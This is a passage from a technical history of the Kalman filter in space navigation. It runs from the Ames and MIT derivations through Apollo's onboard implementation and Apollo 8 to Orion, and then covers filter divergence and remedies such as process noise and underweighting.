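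They wrote it for the engineers who would have to design the system. They mostly referred readers to Kalman for the proof and explained the correction step in ordinary terms. If a sighting matches the prediction exactly, the estimate should not change, so it is natural to correct the estimate by some multiple of the difference between the sighting and the prediction.

### From the planned path to the latest estimate

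The standard way to apply a linear theory to a nonlinear problem is to pick a reference path, usually the planned one, and work with small deviations from it. If $r$ is the spacecraft's position, $r_R$ the planned position at the same moment and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$g(r) \approx g(r_R) + G\,(r - r_R).$$

$G$ is a three-by-three table of the rates at which each component of the acceleration changes with each coordinate. The approximation keeps the first-order terms of a Taylor series and drops the rest. Subtracting the equation for the planned path leaves a linear equation for the six deviations $x$:

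$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F x, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ G & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row means that an error in velocity changes the position, and the bottom row means that an error in position changes the acceleration. Solving the equation from one sighting to the next gives the transition matrix $\Phi$, and linearizing the measured angles in the same way gives the measurement matrix $H$.

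The approximation is very good close to the reference path and poor far from it. If a spacecraft is supposed to be 50,000 km from the center of the Earth but is 10 km farther out, the linear formula gets the change in the Earth's pull wrong by about 0.03%. If it is 5,000 km farther out, the error is about 15%. The angles have the same problem. At 50,000 km, one more kilometer of distance shrinks the angle $\gamma$ (half the width of the Earth's disc) by 0.53 seconds of arc, but at 55,000 km by only 0.44.

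This is acceptable on a flight that goes roughly to plan, but not in an abort. If the crew fires the engine to come home early, the spacecraft may soon be thousands of kilometers from the planned path, when navigation matters most.

Smith and colleagues derived their filter using a reference path, then made two changes for the version that would run on board. They saw that the estimate itself doesn't need the linear approximation. The computer can predict the state by integrating the full equations of motion numerically from the last estimate, and it can calculate the expected angles from the exact geometry. The correction becomes

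$$\hat{x}_n = \hat{x}_n^- + K_n\left(z_n - h(\hat{x}_n^-)\right),$$

where $\hat{x}$ now stands for the full position and velocity instead of deviations, and $h$ is the exact formula for the angles.

Only the covariance matrix and the gain still need $\Phi$ and $H$. For these, they proposed linearizing around the latest estimate instead of the planned path. The covariance matrix describes the difference between the estimate and the true state, and the estimate is usually closer to the true state than the planned path is. After an abort, the distance from the original plan therefore doesn't matter, as long as the estimate has stayed reasonably good. Engineers now call this version the extended Kalman filter.

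The computer therefore has to calculate $\Phi$ during the flight, which it does by integrating six imaginary deviations along the estimated path. Each deviation starts as one unit in one of the six numbers, with zeros in the other five. At the time of the next sighting, the six results are the columns of $\Phi$. This takes more computing than looking up stored values, but stored values would have been awkward because nobody knew before launch exactly when the crew would take its sightings.

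Kalman's proof of optimality covers linear systems, so it applies only approximately to a filter that linearizes around its own estimate. The gain in such a filter also depends on the estimate, and therefore on the measurements, so engineers can calculate the expected accuracy before launch only for an assumed path. If the estimate is badly wrong, the filter computes $\Phi$ and $H$ far from the true state, which can make the next estimate worse.

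### Sightings at irregular times

The formula for the covariance matrix that Smith and colleagues took from Kalman's theory went from one sighting to the next in a single step. Without disturbances, it reads

$$P_{n+1}^- = \Phi\left(P_n^- - K_n H P_n^-\right)\Phi^T.$$

The engineers split the filter into the two operations in the cycle described earlier. One shrinks the covariance matrix when a sighting arrives, and the other carries it forward in time.

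The algebra is the same, but the split makes the filter much more flexible. The combined formula gives the covariance matrix only at the moment just before a sighting. With separate operations, the computer can carry the matrix forward to any moment, for instance to check how well the crew knows the velocity before firing the engine. It can also process two measurements taken at the same moment without carrying the matrix forward between them.

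Suppose the crew in the two-number example takes its first sighting at 1,000 seconds and misses the one at 2,000. The computer then carries the covariance matrix forward over 2,000 seconds instead of 1,000. By the sighting at 3,000 seconds, the variance of the position has grown to 4.67 instead of 1.67, so the filter gives the new sighting more weight, with a gain for position of 0.82 instead of 0.63. After that sighting, the standard deviation of the position is 0.91 km, compared with 0.79 km if the crew had taken all three sightings. The standard deviation of the velocity is only slightly higher, at 0.42 m/s instead of 0.41.

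The onboard computer would run through the cycle once each time the crew took a sighting, then wait for the next one. Smith and colleagues pointed out that with sightings far apart, the computer could stay off most of the time to save power. It would need only modest speed, although a long wait for the new estimate would be undesirable.

### The Ames simulation

To test the scheme, Smith and colleagues wrote a Fortran program for the IBM 704 mainframe. The program used about 13,000 words of storage and took roughly 15 minutes to simulate the first two and a half hours of a flight around the Moon. The simulated crew took its first sighting half an hour after launch into the lunar path and another every 6 minutes, for a total of 20 sightings. Each sighting measured three angles.

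The simulation used four telescopes, whose errors had standard deviations of 5, 20, 50 and 200 seconds of arc. All four runs had the same launch errors and the same sequence of random sighting errors, scaled up or down, so any difference in the results came from the quality of the telescope. The launch errors did not need to vary as well, because doubling both kinds of error only doubles the filter's errors, and so only their ratio affects how quickly the estimate improves.

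With the 20-second telescope, the filter's expected error after the last sighting was 4.8 km, compared with roughly 30 km for a crew that took no sightings and relied on the plan. The program also predicted how far the spacecraft would miss its planned point near the Moon. This prediction started at zero because the filter's starting estimate was based on a perfect launch. It then rose toward the true figure of 4,528 km, more slowly with the poorer telescopes because the filter gave their readings less weight.

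Smith and colleagues then halved the interval to 3 minutes, which gave 39 sightings in the same two hours. The expected error fell by about 20% in position and 17% in velocity. Had the filter used only the sightings, nearly doubling their number should have cut the errors by about 28%, since such errors fall with the square root of the number of readings. The improvement was probably smaller because the filter also uses what engineers know about the launch, and extra sightings don't add to that.

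The simulated errors in these runs had exactly the statistics that the filter assumed. The runs therefore showed that the calculation worked and how accurate it could be, but not how the filter would perform with a wrong model. Three further runs tested this by adding a constant error of 5 seconds of arc, which the filter did not account for, to one angle at a time. The constant error had almost no effect in either of the two angles that give the Earth's direction. In $\gamma$, it increased the errors in position and velocity by about a third, even though it was only a quarter of the size of the random errors. Smith and colleagues concluded that designers should look carefully at some types of constant error.

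### Battin's version at MIT

Richard Battin's report from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory is dated September 1961, two months before the Ames report, and he revised it in May 1962. Its derivation of the filter needs much less mathematics than Kalman's. Battin assumed that the crew measures one angle at a time. The angle's deviation from its planned value is $h^T x$ plus an instrument error $\alpha$ with variance $\sigma^2$, where $h$ is a column of six coefficients. The last three coefficients are zero because the angle doesn't depend on velocity.

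Battin took over from Kalman the idea that the new estimate should be the old one plus a weight $w$ times the residual. The error after the correction is then

$$\tilde{x} = (I - w h^T)\,\tilde{x}^- - w\,\alpha.$$

Battin chose the weight that minimizes the expected square of this error, as Hampton's tutorial later did:

$$w = \frac{P^- h}{h^T P^- h + \sigma^2}.$$

This is Kalman's gain for a single measurement. Battin also showed that changing $w$ by $y$ increases the expected squared error by the denominator times the squared length of $y$, so any other weight is worse. An engineer who knew least squares could follow the whole argument in a page or two.

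Battin's filter worked entirely with deviations from a reference path chosen before launch, and he assumed these deviations would stay small. It therefore lacked the protection against large departures from the plan that Smith and colleagues got by linearizing around the estimate. But Battin used the filter's covariance matrix to choose the sightings, whereas Smith and colleagues had taken the schedule of sightings as given.

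At each of a series of decision points, the crew could take a sighting, fire the engine or do nothing. Battin's first rule was to fire the engine if the uncertainty in the computed velocity change was a small enough fraction of the change itself. Otherwise, a second rule decided whether to take a sighting. The computer went through 40 possible sightings, each pairing one of the 20 brightest stars with the horizon of the Earth or the Moon. It ruled out those that the crew could not make, such as any within 15 degrees of the Sun. For each of the others it calculated how much the sighting would reduce the uncertainty in where the spacecraft would arrive, and it picked the best one. If $s_-$ is the root-mean-square uncertainty in the arrival point without the sighting and $s_+$ the uncertainty with it, the crew took the sighting only if

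$$\sqrt{\frac{s_-^2 - s_+^2}{s_-^2}}$$

exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 0.2 means that a sighting must reduce the uncertainty by at least 2%, and a threshold of 0.5 means at least 13%.

Battin could test these rules from the covariance matrix alone, without simulating actual flights. The sample flight passed about 60 miles (97 km) above the Moon, and the crew fired the engine at 5, 20, 52 and 61.5 hours. For the first eight hours the threshold was 0.1, which allowed frequent sightings. After that Battin varied it, with these results on arrival near the Moon.

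| Threshold after 8 hours | Sightings | Total velocity change (m/s) | Uncertainty in position (km) | Distance from planned point (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 115 | 23 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 25 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 26 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 35 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 30 | 1.4 | 28 |

With 40 sightings instead of 115, the crew would still have known its position to within about 2 km, but it would have needed 50% more velocity change and would have passed the Moon three times as far from the planned point. The uncertainty in the last row looks too low. Battin's explanation was that three sightings happened to come after the final engine firing with the threshold at 0.6, compared with two at 0.5. Sightings after the final firing improve the crew's estimate of its position, but the crew can't use them to bring the spacecraft closer to the planned point.

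On the flight with 40 sightings, the uncertainty in the arrival point was still about 4,070 km after the first sighting. After the 27th, nineteen and a half hours into the flight, it had fallen to about 100 km.

The rule for firing the engine worked well except for the last correction before the Moon, where the velocity change needed grows so quickly that timing is critical. Battin eventually set all the firing times in advance. Lighting also affected accuracy, because the crew could use only the sunlit parts of the horizons. When Battin tried six different positions for the Sun, the number of sightings stayed between 39 and 41, but the final uncertainty in position ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 km.

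### Who did what

Battin credited Schmidt and his associates at Ames with the original application of Kalman's theory to space navigation, and he thanked Schmidt for pointing him to Kalman's "excellent work". The report cites a 1962 Ames paper, so at least some of this credit dates from the revision that May.

Battin also described his research as independent of the Ames work, though he credited Kalman with the step-by-step form of the estimate. He claimed credit for the simple derivation, a method for finding the best plane in which to measure the angle between a star and a planet, and a way of handling sighting errors that are correlated over time. But Gerald Smith, the lead author of the Ames report, corrected a basic mistake in Battin's first treatment of correlated errors.

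The Ames report doesn't discuss the MIT work, and none of its nine references is to Battin. McGee and Schmidt's later history also puts Ames first, so the two groups don't disagree about priority.

The credit within Ames is harder to divide. SpaceRef and Schmidt's son both attribute the nonlinear version to Schmidt alone. The 1961 report lists three authors, Smith first, and doesn't separate their contributions. Schmidt left for Lockheed that year.

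Schmidt's name nevertheless became attached to the method. By the mid-1960s, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center could read Kenelly's *Introduction to the Kalman-Schmidt Filter*, an article for technical staff who knew little probability theory. SpaceRef and NASA call the nonlinear version that Ames developed the "Schmidt-Kalman filter". But engineers today usually reserve that name for a different variant, which allows for the uncertainty caused by constant errors, such as a misaligned telescope, without estimating those errors.

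## Fitting the filter into Apollo's computer, and what it did in flight

The Ames simulation ran on a mainframe and used about 13,000 words of storage. Apollo's command module and lunar module each carried a guidance computer with only 2,048 words of erasable memory, plus 36,864 words of fixed memory for programs and constants. *Application of Kalman Filtering Techniques to the Apollo Program* (Battin and Levine, 1970), a chapter of AGARD's textbook, describes the filter that MIT programmed for this computer.

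Each word of data held a sign and 14 binary digits, or about four decimal digits. The navigation programs used pairs of words, giving 28 binary digits, or about eight decimal digits. With short words, rounding errors can ruin the covariance matrix, though Kalman and Bucy had expected such errors to matter little.

### How rounding destroys a variance

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. The state is a single number, its variance before the measurement is $p = 1$, and a very accurate instrument measures it with an error variance of $r = 0.00001$. The variance after the measurement should be

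$$\frac{pr}{p+r} \approx 0.00001,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.00316.

The ordinary cycle first computes the variance of the residual, $p + r = 1.00001$, which the computer rounds to 1.000. The gain is then $1/1.000 = 1$, and the new variance is $(1-1) \times 1 = 0$. With a variance of zero and no disturbances in the model, the gain for every later reading is $0/(0+r) = 0$, so no further data can correct the filter's estimate, however far it is from the truth.

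The longer formula from Hampton's derivation, $(1-k)^2 p + k^2 r$, would give the right answer here because it adds two positive terms instead of subtracting nearly equal ones. It takes more arithmetic when the state has several numbers.

With two numbers in the state, the computed variance can even become negative. After a long coast, most of the error in position comes from the error in velocity, so the two are almost perfectly correlated. Take a covariance matrix of this kind, in arbitrary units, and let the same instrument measure the first number:

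$$P^- = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 5 & 8.334 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the residual rounds to 3.000, and the gain for the second number is $5/3.000$, which rounds to 1.667. The new variance of the second number should be about 0.0007, but the computer gets

$$8.334 - 1.667 \times 5 = 8.334 - 8.335 = -0.001.$$

A negative variance is meaningless, but the computer keeps using it. If another instrument later measures the second number with an error variance of 0.002, the gain is $-0.001/(-0.001+0.002) = -1$. The filter then moves its estimate away from the reading by the full size of the residual.

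Stanley Schmidt ran into this problem later in the 1960s, while helping to design a filter for the C-5, a large military transport aircraft. In an account included in AGARD, he and two colleagues report that their filter worked in simulations with 28 binary digits. With the 14 digits of the proposed onboard arithmetic, negative variances appeared in the first or second cycle. They traced the problem to a measurement variance so small that adding it to the variance of the prediction changed nothing, as in the example with a single number.

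Schmidt and his colleagues fixed this by increasing the predicted part of the residual's variance by 1%. In the single-number example, this gives a gain of 0.9901 and a new variance of 0.0099, which is far larger than the true variance, but the filter still responds to later readings. They accepted weights that were slightly worse than optimal because other errors in the system reduced accuracy more.

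### Potter's square root

James Potter of the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory found a more general solution. His filter does not store the covariance matrix $P$ at all, but a matrix $W$ for which

$$P = W W^T.$$

$W$ is a square root of $P$ in this sense. Each variance on the diagonal of $P$ is the sum of the squares of one row of $W$, so it can't be negative, however badly the computer rounds $W$.

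Potter also found how to update $W$ directly after a single measurement. With $h$ for the measurement's coefficients and $\sigma^2$ for its error variance, as in Battin's derivation, the computer calculates

$$u = W^T h, \qquad a = u^T u + \sigma^2, \qquad w = \frac{W u}{a}.$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the residual and $w$ is the usual Kalman gain. The new square root is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{w\,u^T}{1 + \sqrt{\sigma^2/a}}.$$

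Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by its own transpose gives exactly the covariance matrix that Kalman's formula would give without rounding.

In the single-number example, $W = 1$, $h = 1$ and $u = 1$. The computer again rounds $a$ to 1.000, so $w = 1$. But $\sigma^2$ also appears in the second formula, where it isn't lost. Its square root is 0.003162, the denominator rounds to 1.003, and $1/1.003$ is 0.9970. The new root is therefore

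$$1 - 0.9970 = 0.0030.$$

The true value is 0.00316, so the answer is about 5% too low. The subtraction still lost most of the digits, but the filter keeps a usable gain for later readings. Square roots help because they vary over a smaller range. The measurement reduces the variance by a factor of 100,000 but the standard deviation by a factor of only about 316, which four digits can represent.

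The square root takes more storage, because $W$ isn't symmetric. For a state of six numbers, the computer stores all 36 elements instead of the 21 distinct ones in $P$.

### The version that flew

Battin and Levine adopted $W$ partly because rounding errors might otherwise build up over a long series of calculations until the covariance matrix was no longer valid. They considered its main computational advantage to be that it was easy to carry forward in time. Each column of $W$ has the form of a small error in position and velocity, and it changes as such an error would. If $e$ is the part of a column that refers to position, then

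$$\frac{d^2 e}{dt^2} = G e,$$

where $G$ is the table of gravity gradients from the linearized equations of motion. The computer integrated this equation once for each column. Smith and colleagues had also proposed integrating six small deviations, but only to obtain the transition matrix $\Phi$, which the computer then had to multiply by the covariance matrix on both sides. Apollo's computer got the new $W$ directly.

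The computer carried the estimate forward with a method from nineteenth-century astronomy. If only one body attracted the spacecraft, its path would be a simple curve with a known formula. The computer calculated that curve and integrated only the small difference caused by other forces, such as the pull of the Sun. When the difference grew too large, it started again from a new curve. Its longest time step was 4,000 seconds, but the limit was much shorter close to the Earth, about four minutes in a low orbit.

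The computer processed measurements one at a time, so it never had to invert a matrix. Some instruments produced several numbers at once, and the programmers split these up. For example, when the command module's navigator tracked the lunar module through the sextant, the result was a direction in space. The computer converted it into the angles between the lunar module and two imaginary stars, and made a separate correction for each angle.

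This let one routine handle all the instruments, with a different $h$ for each kind of measurement. The state could have up to nine numbers. In lunar orbit, the extra three were the position of a landmark on the surface. For the lunar module's radar, two of the extra three were constant errors in the antenna's angles, because the antenna and the unit that measured the spacecraft's orientation were not mounted rigidly together.

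Between the Earth and the Moon, the navigator turned the sextant until a star appeared to touch a landmark or the horizon, then pressed a button to record the angle and the time. He also had to tell the computer which star and landmark he had used. The computer then displayed a correction and changed its estimate only if he approved. If he had sighted the wrong star, he could reject the correction.

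The filter also needed a starting value for $W$. The programmers made it a diagonal matrix, which treats the errors in position and velocity as uncorrelated at first. One set of values for a lunar landing mission was as follows.

| Use | Starting uncertainty in each coordinate |
|---|---|
| Between the Earth and the Moon | 30,000 feet (9.1 km) and 30 feet per second (9.1 m/s) |
| Rendezvous | 10,000 feet (3.0 km) and 10 feet per second (3.0 m/s) |
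| Radar angle errors, lunar module | 15 milliradians (0.86 degrees) |
| Lunar orbit, spacecraft | zero for both position and velocity |
| Lunar orbit, landmark | 10 km |

The zeros for lunar orbit make the filter treat the spacecraft's orbit as known exactly and assign the whole residual to the landmark. With these settings, a crew's sightings would locate a landmark or landing site but would not correct the orbit.

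The equation for $W$ is simple only if the model has no random disturbances, so Battin and Levine left them out. The elements of $W$ then tend to shrink as sightings accumulate, until new measurements stop affecting the estimate, even without rounding errors. To prevent this, they reset $W$ periodically.

### What "used on Apollo" means

The Kalman filter flew on Apollo as part of the onboard navigation system, but Battin and Levine call ground tracking the primary system for navigating to the Moon. The onboard system had to confirm that the trajectory was safe and be able to bring the crew home if they lost contact with the ground.

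The flight procedures assigned the same roles. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Guidance System Operations Plan for Manned CM Earth Orbital and Lunar Missions* (1968) lists the programs the crew would use in each phase of flight. On a normal flight to the Moon, the ground radioed the command module its position and velocity, along with instructions for course corrections. The program for taking star sightings while traveling between the Earth and the Moon appears only under aborts that the onboard computer had to plan by itself.

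The filter had a larger role once the spacecraft reached the Moon. The plan lists landmark navigation as part of normal operations in lunar orbit. Both spacecraft also had programs for rendezvous, when the lunar module returned from the surface to meet the command module. The command module measured the direction of the lunar module with its sextant and the distance by radio. The lunar module's radar measured distance, closing speed and two angles about once a minute. Each computer ran its own filter on its own measurements, so the two solutions were independent.

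Battin and Levine don't name the estimator the ground computers used. It was probably batch least squares, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's method, so Apollo's accurate arrivals at the Moon aren't evidence that the missions needed Kalman's filter.

The lunar module's program for Apollo 11 includes a file named *KALMAN_FILTER.agc* (1969). The file is part of the autopilot that controlled which way the lunar module pointed, and has nothing to do with finding the spacecraft's position. The routine takes the firing times of the small control jets, limits them to a tenth of a second, and calculates the resulting torque. It then calculates how much the jets should have changed the spacecraft's rotation. A comment in the code describes the torque as an input for a filter, but the routine has no covariance matrix and computes no gain.

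### Apollo 8

Apollo 8 carried the first crew to the Moon in December 1968, eight years and nine months after Kalman published his paper. Jim Lovell took the sightings. The plan was for him to measure angles between stars and the horizons of the Earth and Moon, because horizons were simpler to use than landmarks.

The Earth's horizon was a poor target because the atmosphere blurs it. A filter in the sextant, meant to sharpen the contrast between land and water, removed the blue light that would have helped. In the radio transcript on Spacelog, Lovell told the ground that it was "very indefinite of where to put the star". He used a fairly solid line that he could see through the haze.

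He only had to choose the same height each time, because the computer could allow for a constant offset. He had practiced on a simulator at MIT a few weeks before the launch. After his first sightings in flight, from about 56,000 km away, engineers estimated that he was using a line 18.2 km above the surface, and the crew's computer received that value. A later estimate was closer to 23 km, but the difference was too small to matter.

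Battin and Levine followed the onboard estimate of how closely the spacecraft would pass the Moon. The true closest point was about 127 km above the surface. After the first course correction, the computer received a new position and velocity from the ground, and its prediction was very close to correct. Lovell then took a long series of sightings on the Earth's horizon, and by the end of it the prediction had worsened to 59 km below the Moon's surface.

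The spacecraft was far from both bodies during these sightings. The sextant was accurate to about 10 seconds of arc. Lovell took some of the later sightings 278,000 km from the Earth, where an error of that size shifts the calculated position by about 13 km. The starting value of $W$ may also have contributed. A filter that starts with an uncertainty of 9 km and 9 m/s gives little weight to the ground's estimate, even if that estimate is very good.

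Nine more sightings on the Earth moved the prediction to about 41 km above the true value. Lovell then switched to the Moon's horizon, at a distance of about 93,000 km. The first few of these sightings changed the estimate considerably and the rest hardly at all, which left the prediction at 124 km. After a final series closer to the Moon, it was 2.4 km below the value engineers later reconstructed from ground tracking. Ground controllers still sent their own figures before the spacecraft entered lunar orbit, as planned, but these barely changed the onboard estimate.

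Engineers used the return flight to test the backup role. Lovell took 138 sightings on the way home, while the ground again did the primary navigation and sent a new position and velocity when the crew corrected their course. To find out how the onboard navigation would have done without that help, engineers reran the flight in a simulation. They started with the onboard estimate from when the spacecraft came out from behind the Moon, added the course correction as the onboard instruments had measured it, and processed Lovell's actual sightings.

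The simulated onboard estimate of the angle at which the spacecraft would enter the atmosphere differed from the ground's estimate by about 0.1 degrees, within the tolerance of half a degree. Battin and Levine concluded that the system could have brought the crew home safely. The sightings were real, but the starting estimate for the return had benefited from ground tracking earlier in the flight, so the test covered a loss of contact at the Moon, not a whole mission without help from the ground.

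### From Apollo to Orion

NASA's Orion spacecraft still uses this arrangement. It first flew to the Moon, without a crew, on Artemis I in November and December 2022. *An Overview of the Artemis I Navigation Performance* (Holt, D'Souza and Wasinger, 2023) describes four extended Kalman filters, each for particular phases of flight or kinds of measurement. The filter used between the Earth and the Moon has 21 numbers in its state, including position, velocity, errors in the accelerometers and the camera, and small accelerations from sources such as vents.

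Instead of Potter's square root, Orion's filters store the covariance matrix as

$$P = U D U^T,$$

where $U$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros below it, and $D$ has numbers only on its diagonal. As long as the numbers in $D$ are positive, no variance can be negative. The computer doesn't have to calculate any square roots, and it stores 231 numbers for 21 states, as many as the distinct elements of $P$. Holt and colleagues write that the designers chose this form for its numerical stability and efficiency. Like Apollo's computer, Orion's processes measurements one at a time.

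The sightings also measure the same quantities that Smith and colleagues chose at Ames in 1961. A camera photographs the Earth or Moon, and software calculates the direction to the body's center and, from its apparent diameter, its distance. During normal flight the ground can send Orion its position and velocity, so the camera is meant for bringing a crew home if communication is permanently lost. On Artemis I, NASA certified it for that purpose with a two-hour series of images of each body. None of the navigation filters rejected a measurement during the flight.

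Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon and back in April 2026, the kind of flight NASA had described in 1960. According to New Space Economy's *NASA's Post-Artemis II Mission Assessment* (2026), Orion landed 2.9 miles (4.7 km) from its target and entered the atmosphere within 1 mph of the predicted speed. Those results also depended on ground tracking, engine firings and steering during entry, not only on the onboard filters. A better test of the filters would compare their estimates with the path NASA's navigation team reconstructed after the flight. NAIF (2026), NASA's archive for such data, has made that path public.

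## When the filter trusted itself too much

A reconstructed path is a better test of a Kalman filter than the filter's own error estimate, the covariance matrix, because the filter calculates that matrix from its model. If the model is wrong, the true error can grow while the calculated error stays small. Engineers call this failure divergence. They began using the filter before they understood divergence well, and learned to control it largely through practice.

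### A fixed position that isn't fixed

Suppose a filter estimates an object's position along a line, using a model in which the object doesn't move. In fact, the object moves 0.1 km at every step. An instrument measures the position once per step, with an error variance of 1 km². The filter starts with no information about the position.

With this model the filter averages all the readings, so its gain at reading $n$ is $1/n$. After 100 steps the object has moved 10 km, but the average of its positions so far is only 5.05 km. The estimate is therefore 4.95 km behind on average, while the filter's calculated standard deviation is 0.1 km.

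| Readings | Gain | Average error (km) | Standard deviation the filter reports (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 19.95 | 0.05 |

The readings are sound. The hundredth reading is on average 5 km ahead of the prediction, but a gain of 0.01 moves the estimate by only 50 meters. The object moves 100 meters per step, so the estimate falls further behind with every reading.

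Hagar's 1973 University of Texas dissertation, *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, works through a similar case from spaceflight. One spacecraft approaches another in orbit, and the filter assumes the closing speed is constant. To a first approximation, that is true only if the line between the two spacecraft is horizontal. At any other fixed angle, gravity keeps changing the speed. The gain again shrinks with each reading, and the estimate diverges.

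### What engineers found in the 1960s

In April 1964 NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center began funding a year of work on the filter's stability in finding orbits, which Sherman (1965) reported in *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*. In 1967 Schlee, Standish and Toda published a study of filters that work properly for some time and then drift away from the truth. Rounding errors and errors in the model caused the drift, and the remedy was to add a term to the covariance matrix.

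That August, Toda, Schlee and Obsharsky of IBM examined a different failure, in which the filter never settles down. Their paper is in *Collection of Technical Papers on Guidance and Control* (1967), from a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). They simulated a spacecraft in a circular orbit 160 nautical miles (296 km) up. In one set of runs, its telescope sighted three known landmarks per orbit, nine times each. The errors had the statistics the filter assumed, but the filter had to linearize its equations around an estimate that started out wrong.

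Each run began with an error of the same size in all three position coordinates and a corresponding velocity error. The starting covariance matrix matched the size of these errors, so the filter was not overconfident at first. The engineers tried 32 combinations of signs for the errors and kept the worst case. After three orbits, the results were as follows.

| Starting error in each coordinate (km) | Error the filter reports (km) | True error (km) |
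|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 10.7 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| 12.2 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 13.7 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 15.2 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 16.8 | 0.08 | 27 |

The reported error was 263 feet (80 meters) in every run. After the first accurate sightings, the filter shrinks its covariance matrix as if the linear approximation were exact. If the approximation is poor, the remaining error is larger than the matrix indicates, and the filter then gives too little weight to later sightings that could remove it.

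The filter could tolerate less starting error when its instruments were more accurate. With the landmark telescope, accurate to 40 seconds of arc, the starting error had to be below about 10.7 km in each coordinate. With a horizon sensor accurate to only 0.1 degrees, the filter worked even when the estimate started 1,000 miles off along the orbit, but the error was still about 6 km after three orbits. Toda and colleagues therefore tried using the horizon sensor for three orbits and the landmarks after that, which reduced the error to about 60 meters after six orbits.

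They also found that giving the filter false statistics helped. When the starting error was 12.2 km, they overstated the telescope's errors by a factor of 16. The true error after three orbits fell from 1.1 km to 0.37 km, and the filter's reported error rose to 0.38 km, so the estimate was more accurate and the reported error was closer to the true one. When the spacecraft tracked unknown landmarks, understating the initial uncertainty by a factor of four cut the final error from about 610 meters to 150. Both changes make the filter give less weight to the measurements, so it makes smaller corrections while the linear approximation is still poor.

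Understating the initial uncertainty is the opposite of what the theory for linear systems recommends. Nishimura (1970), in *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, distinguished the variance that a filter computes from the actual variance of its error. (The AGARD textbook has a chapter with the same title.) For a single number, putting the assumed variances into Hampton's formula, $(1-k)^2p + k^2r$, gives the computed value $p_c$, and putting in the true ones gives the actual value $p_a$. The difference is

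$$p_c - p_a = (1-k)^2\,(p_c^- - p_a^-) + k^2\,(r_c - r_a).$$

If the assumed variances are at least as large as the true ones, neither term can be negative, so the variance the filter computes is never less than its actual variance. The same holds for matrices and for random disturbances, so an engineer who doesn't know the statistics can stay safe by overstating them.

The guarantee requires the laws of motion and the measurement equations to be right, so it doesn't cover the drifting object or the IBM runs. Overstating the variance can also make the estimate worse. In Nishimura's example, a spacecraft moved at constant speed and was tracked by its distance. Assuming either half or ten times the true variance for the initial speed made the position error overshoot. Nishimura called optimistic settings especially dangerous, because the gain starts out too low, but found that very conservative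 ones often left the error well above the best achievable.

*An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter* (Price, 1968) gave conditions under which the true error stays bounded even if the model's laws of motion are wrong. It appeared in December 1968, the month Apollo 8 flew to the Moon, so the engineers who programmed Apollo's filter had to work without much of this theory.

### Repairs and their costs

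The simplest repair is to add process noise, which means modeling random disturbances to the state. The covariance then stops shrinking and the gain stays above zero. In the drifting example, an obvious choice is a standard deviation of 0.1 km per step, the same size as the real movement. The gain settles at 0.095 and the lag at 0.95 km, which is much better than 4.95 km and rising. But the filter reports an error of only 0.31 km, because it assumes random disturbances that partly cancel out, while the real drift is always in the same direction.

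Increasing the variance tenfold, to 0.1 km² per step, reduces the lag to 0.27 km, and the filter's reported error of 0.52 km is then large enough to cover the true error. But if the object is standing still, the error never falls below about 0.4 km, however many readings the filter receives, whereas the original model would have reached 0.1 km after 100 of them.

Hagar showed that if the error in the model grows without limit, adding process noise delays divergence but doesn't prevent it. The engineer also has to guess how much to add. Other methods give old readings less weight or drop them, but like process noise, they reduce accuracy when the model is right. A filter can instead estimate the amount of process noise from its own residuals as it runs. This worked particularly well in Hagar's simulations, but it takes more computing.

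If engineers know what the model leaves out, they can add it to the state. After 100 readings, a filter that estimates the drifting object's velocity as well as its position has no lag, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.2 km. But if the object is standing still, that error is twice as large as necessary.

Constant instrument errors, or biases, can be added to the state in the same way, but only if the measurements can reveal them. Suppose the object really is still, and the instrument has an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. Each reading shows only the sum of position and bias, so taking more readings cannot separate the two. After 100 readings, a filter that ignores the bias reports an uncertainty of 0.1 km, but the true uncertainty is 0.51 km. A "consider" filter, now called the Schmidt-Kalman filter, accounts for the bias without estimating it and correctly reports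 0.51 km. It does not remove the bias, and it depends on a good guess of how large the bias might be.

Real biases also change slowly. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), the second edition of NASA's handbook on onboard filters, recommends modeling a bias as a quantity that wanders but tends to return to zero. If the filter treats a bias as constant, its estimate can go stale, like that of the drifting object. But the variance of a bias modeled as wandering freely can grow too large for the computer during a long gap between measurements.

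The handbook also warns against feeding the output of one filter into another. Many modern sensors process their own data, so their successive errors are correlated, and the second filter counts the same information repeatedly. For instance, if a sensor reports the average of its last ten readings, a filter that treats 100 such reports as independent will understate its error by a factor of about three.

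Underweighting deals with the problem the IBM engineers found, which arises when very accurate measurements are combined with a poor estimate. Suppose a spacecraft measures its distance from a target 1 km away to within 1 meter, and its position is uncertain by 100 meters both along the line to the target and across it. In the linear approximation, a sideways error doesn't affect the distance, but a sideways error of 100 meters actually adds about 5 meters to it. The filter treats those 5 meters as an error along the line, and then calculates that the spacecraft's position in that direction is accurate to 1 meter.

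Engineers underweight the measurement by increasing the predicted part of the residual's variance, as Schmidt and his colleagues did for the C-5. In this example, a 1% increase makes the filter report 10 meters instead of 1, so it still responds to the next reading. Bill Lear and others developed the method for the Space Shuttle in the 1970s, at first by trial and error, and Artemis I also used it. Underweighting slows the filter down, and if engineers never switch it off, it can limit the filter's eventual accuracy.

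### Checking the residuals

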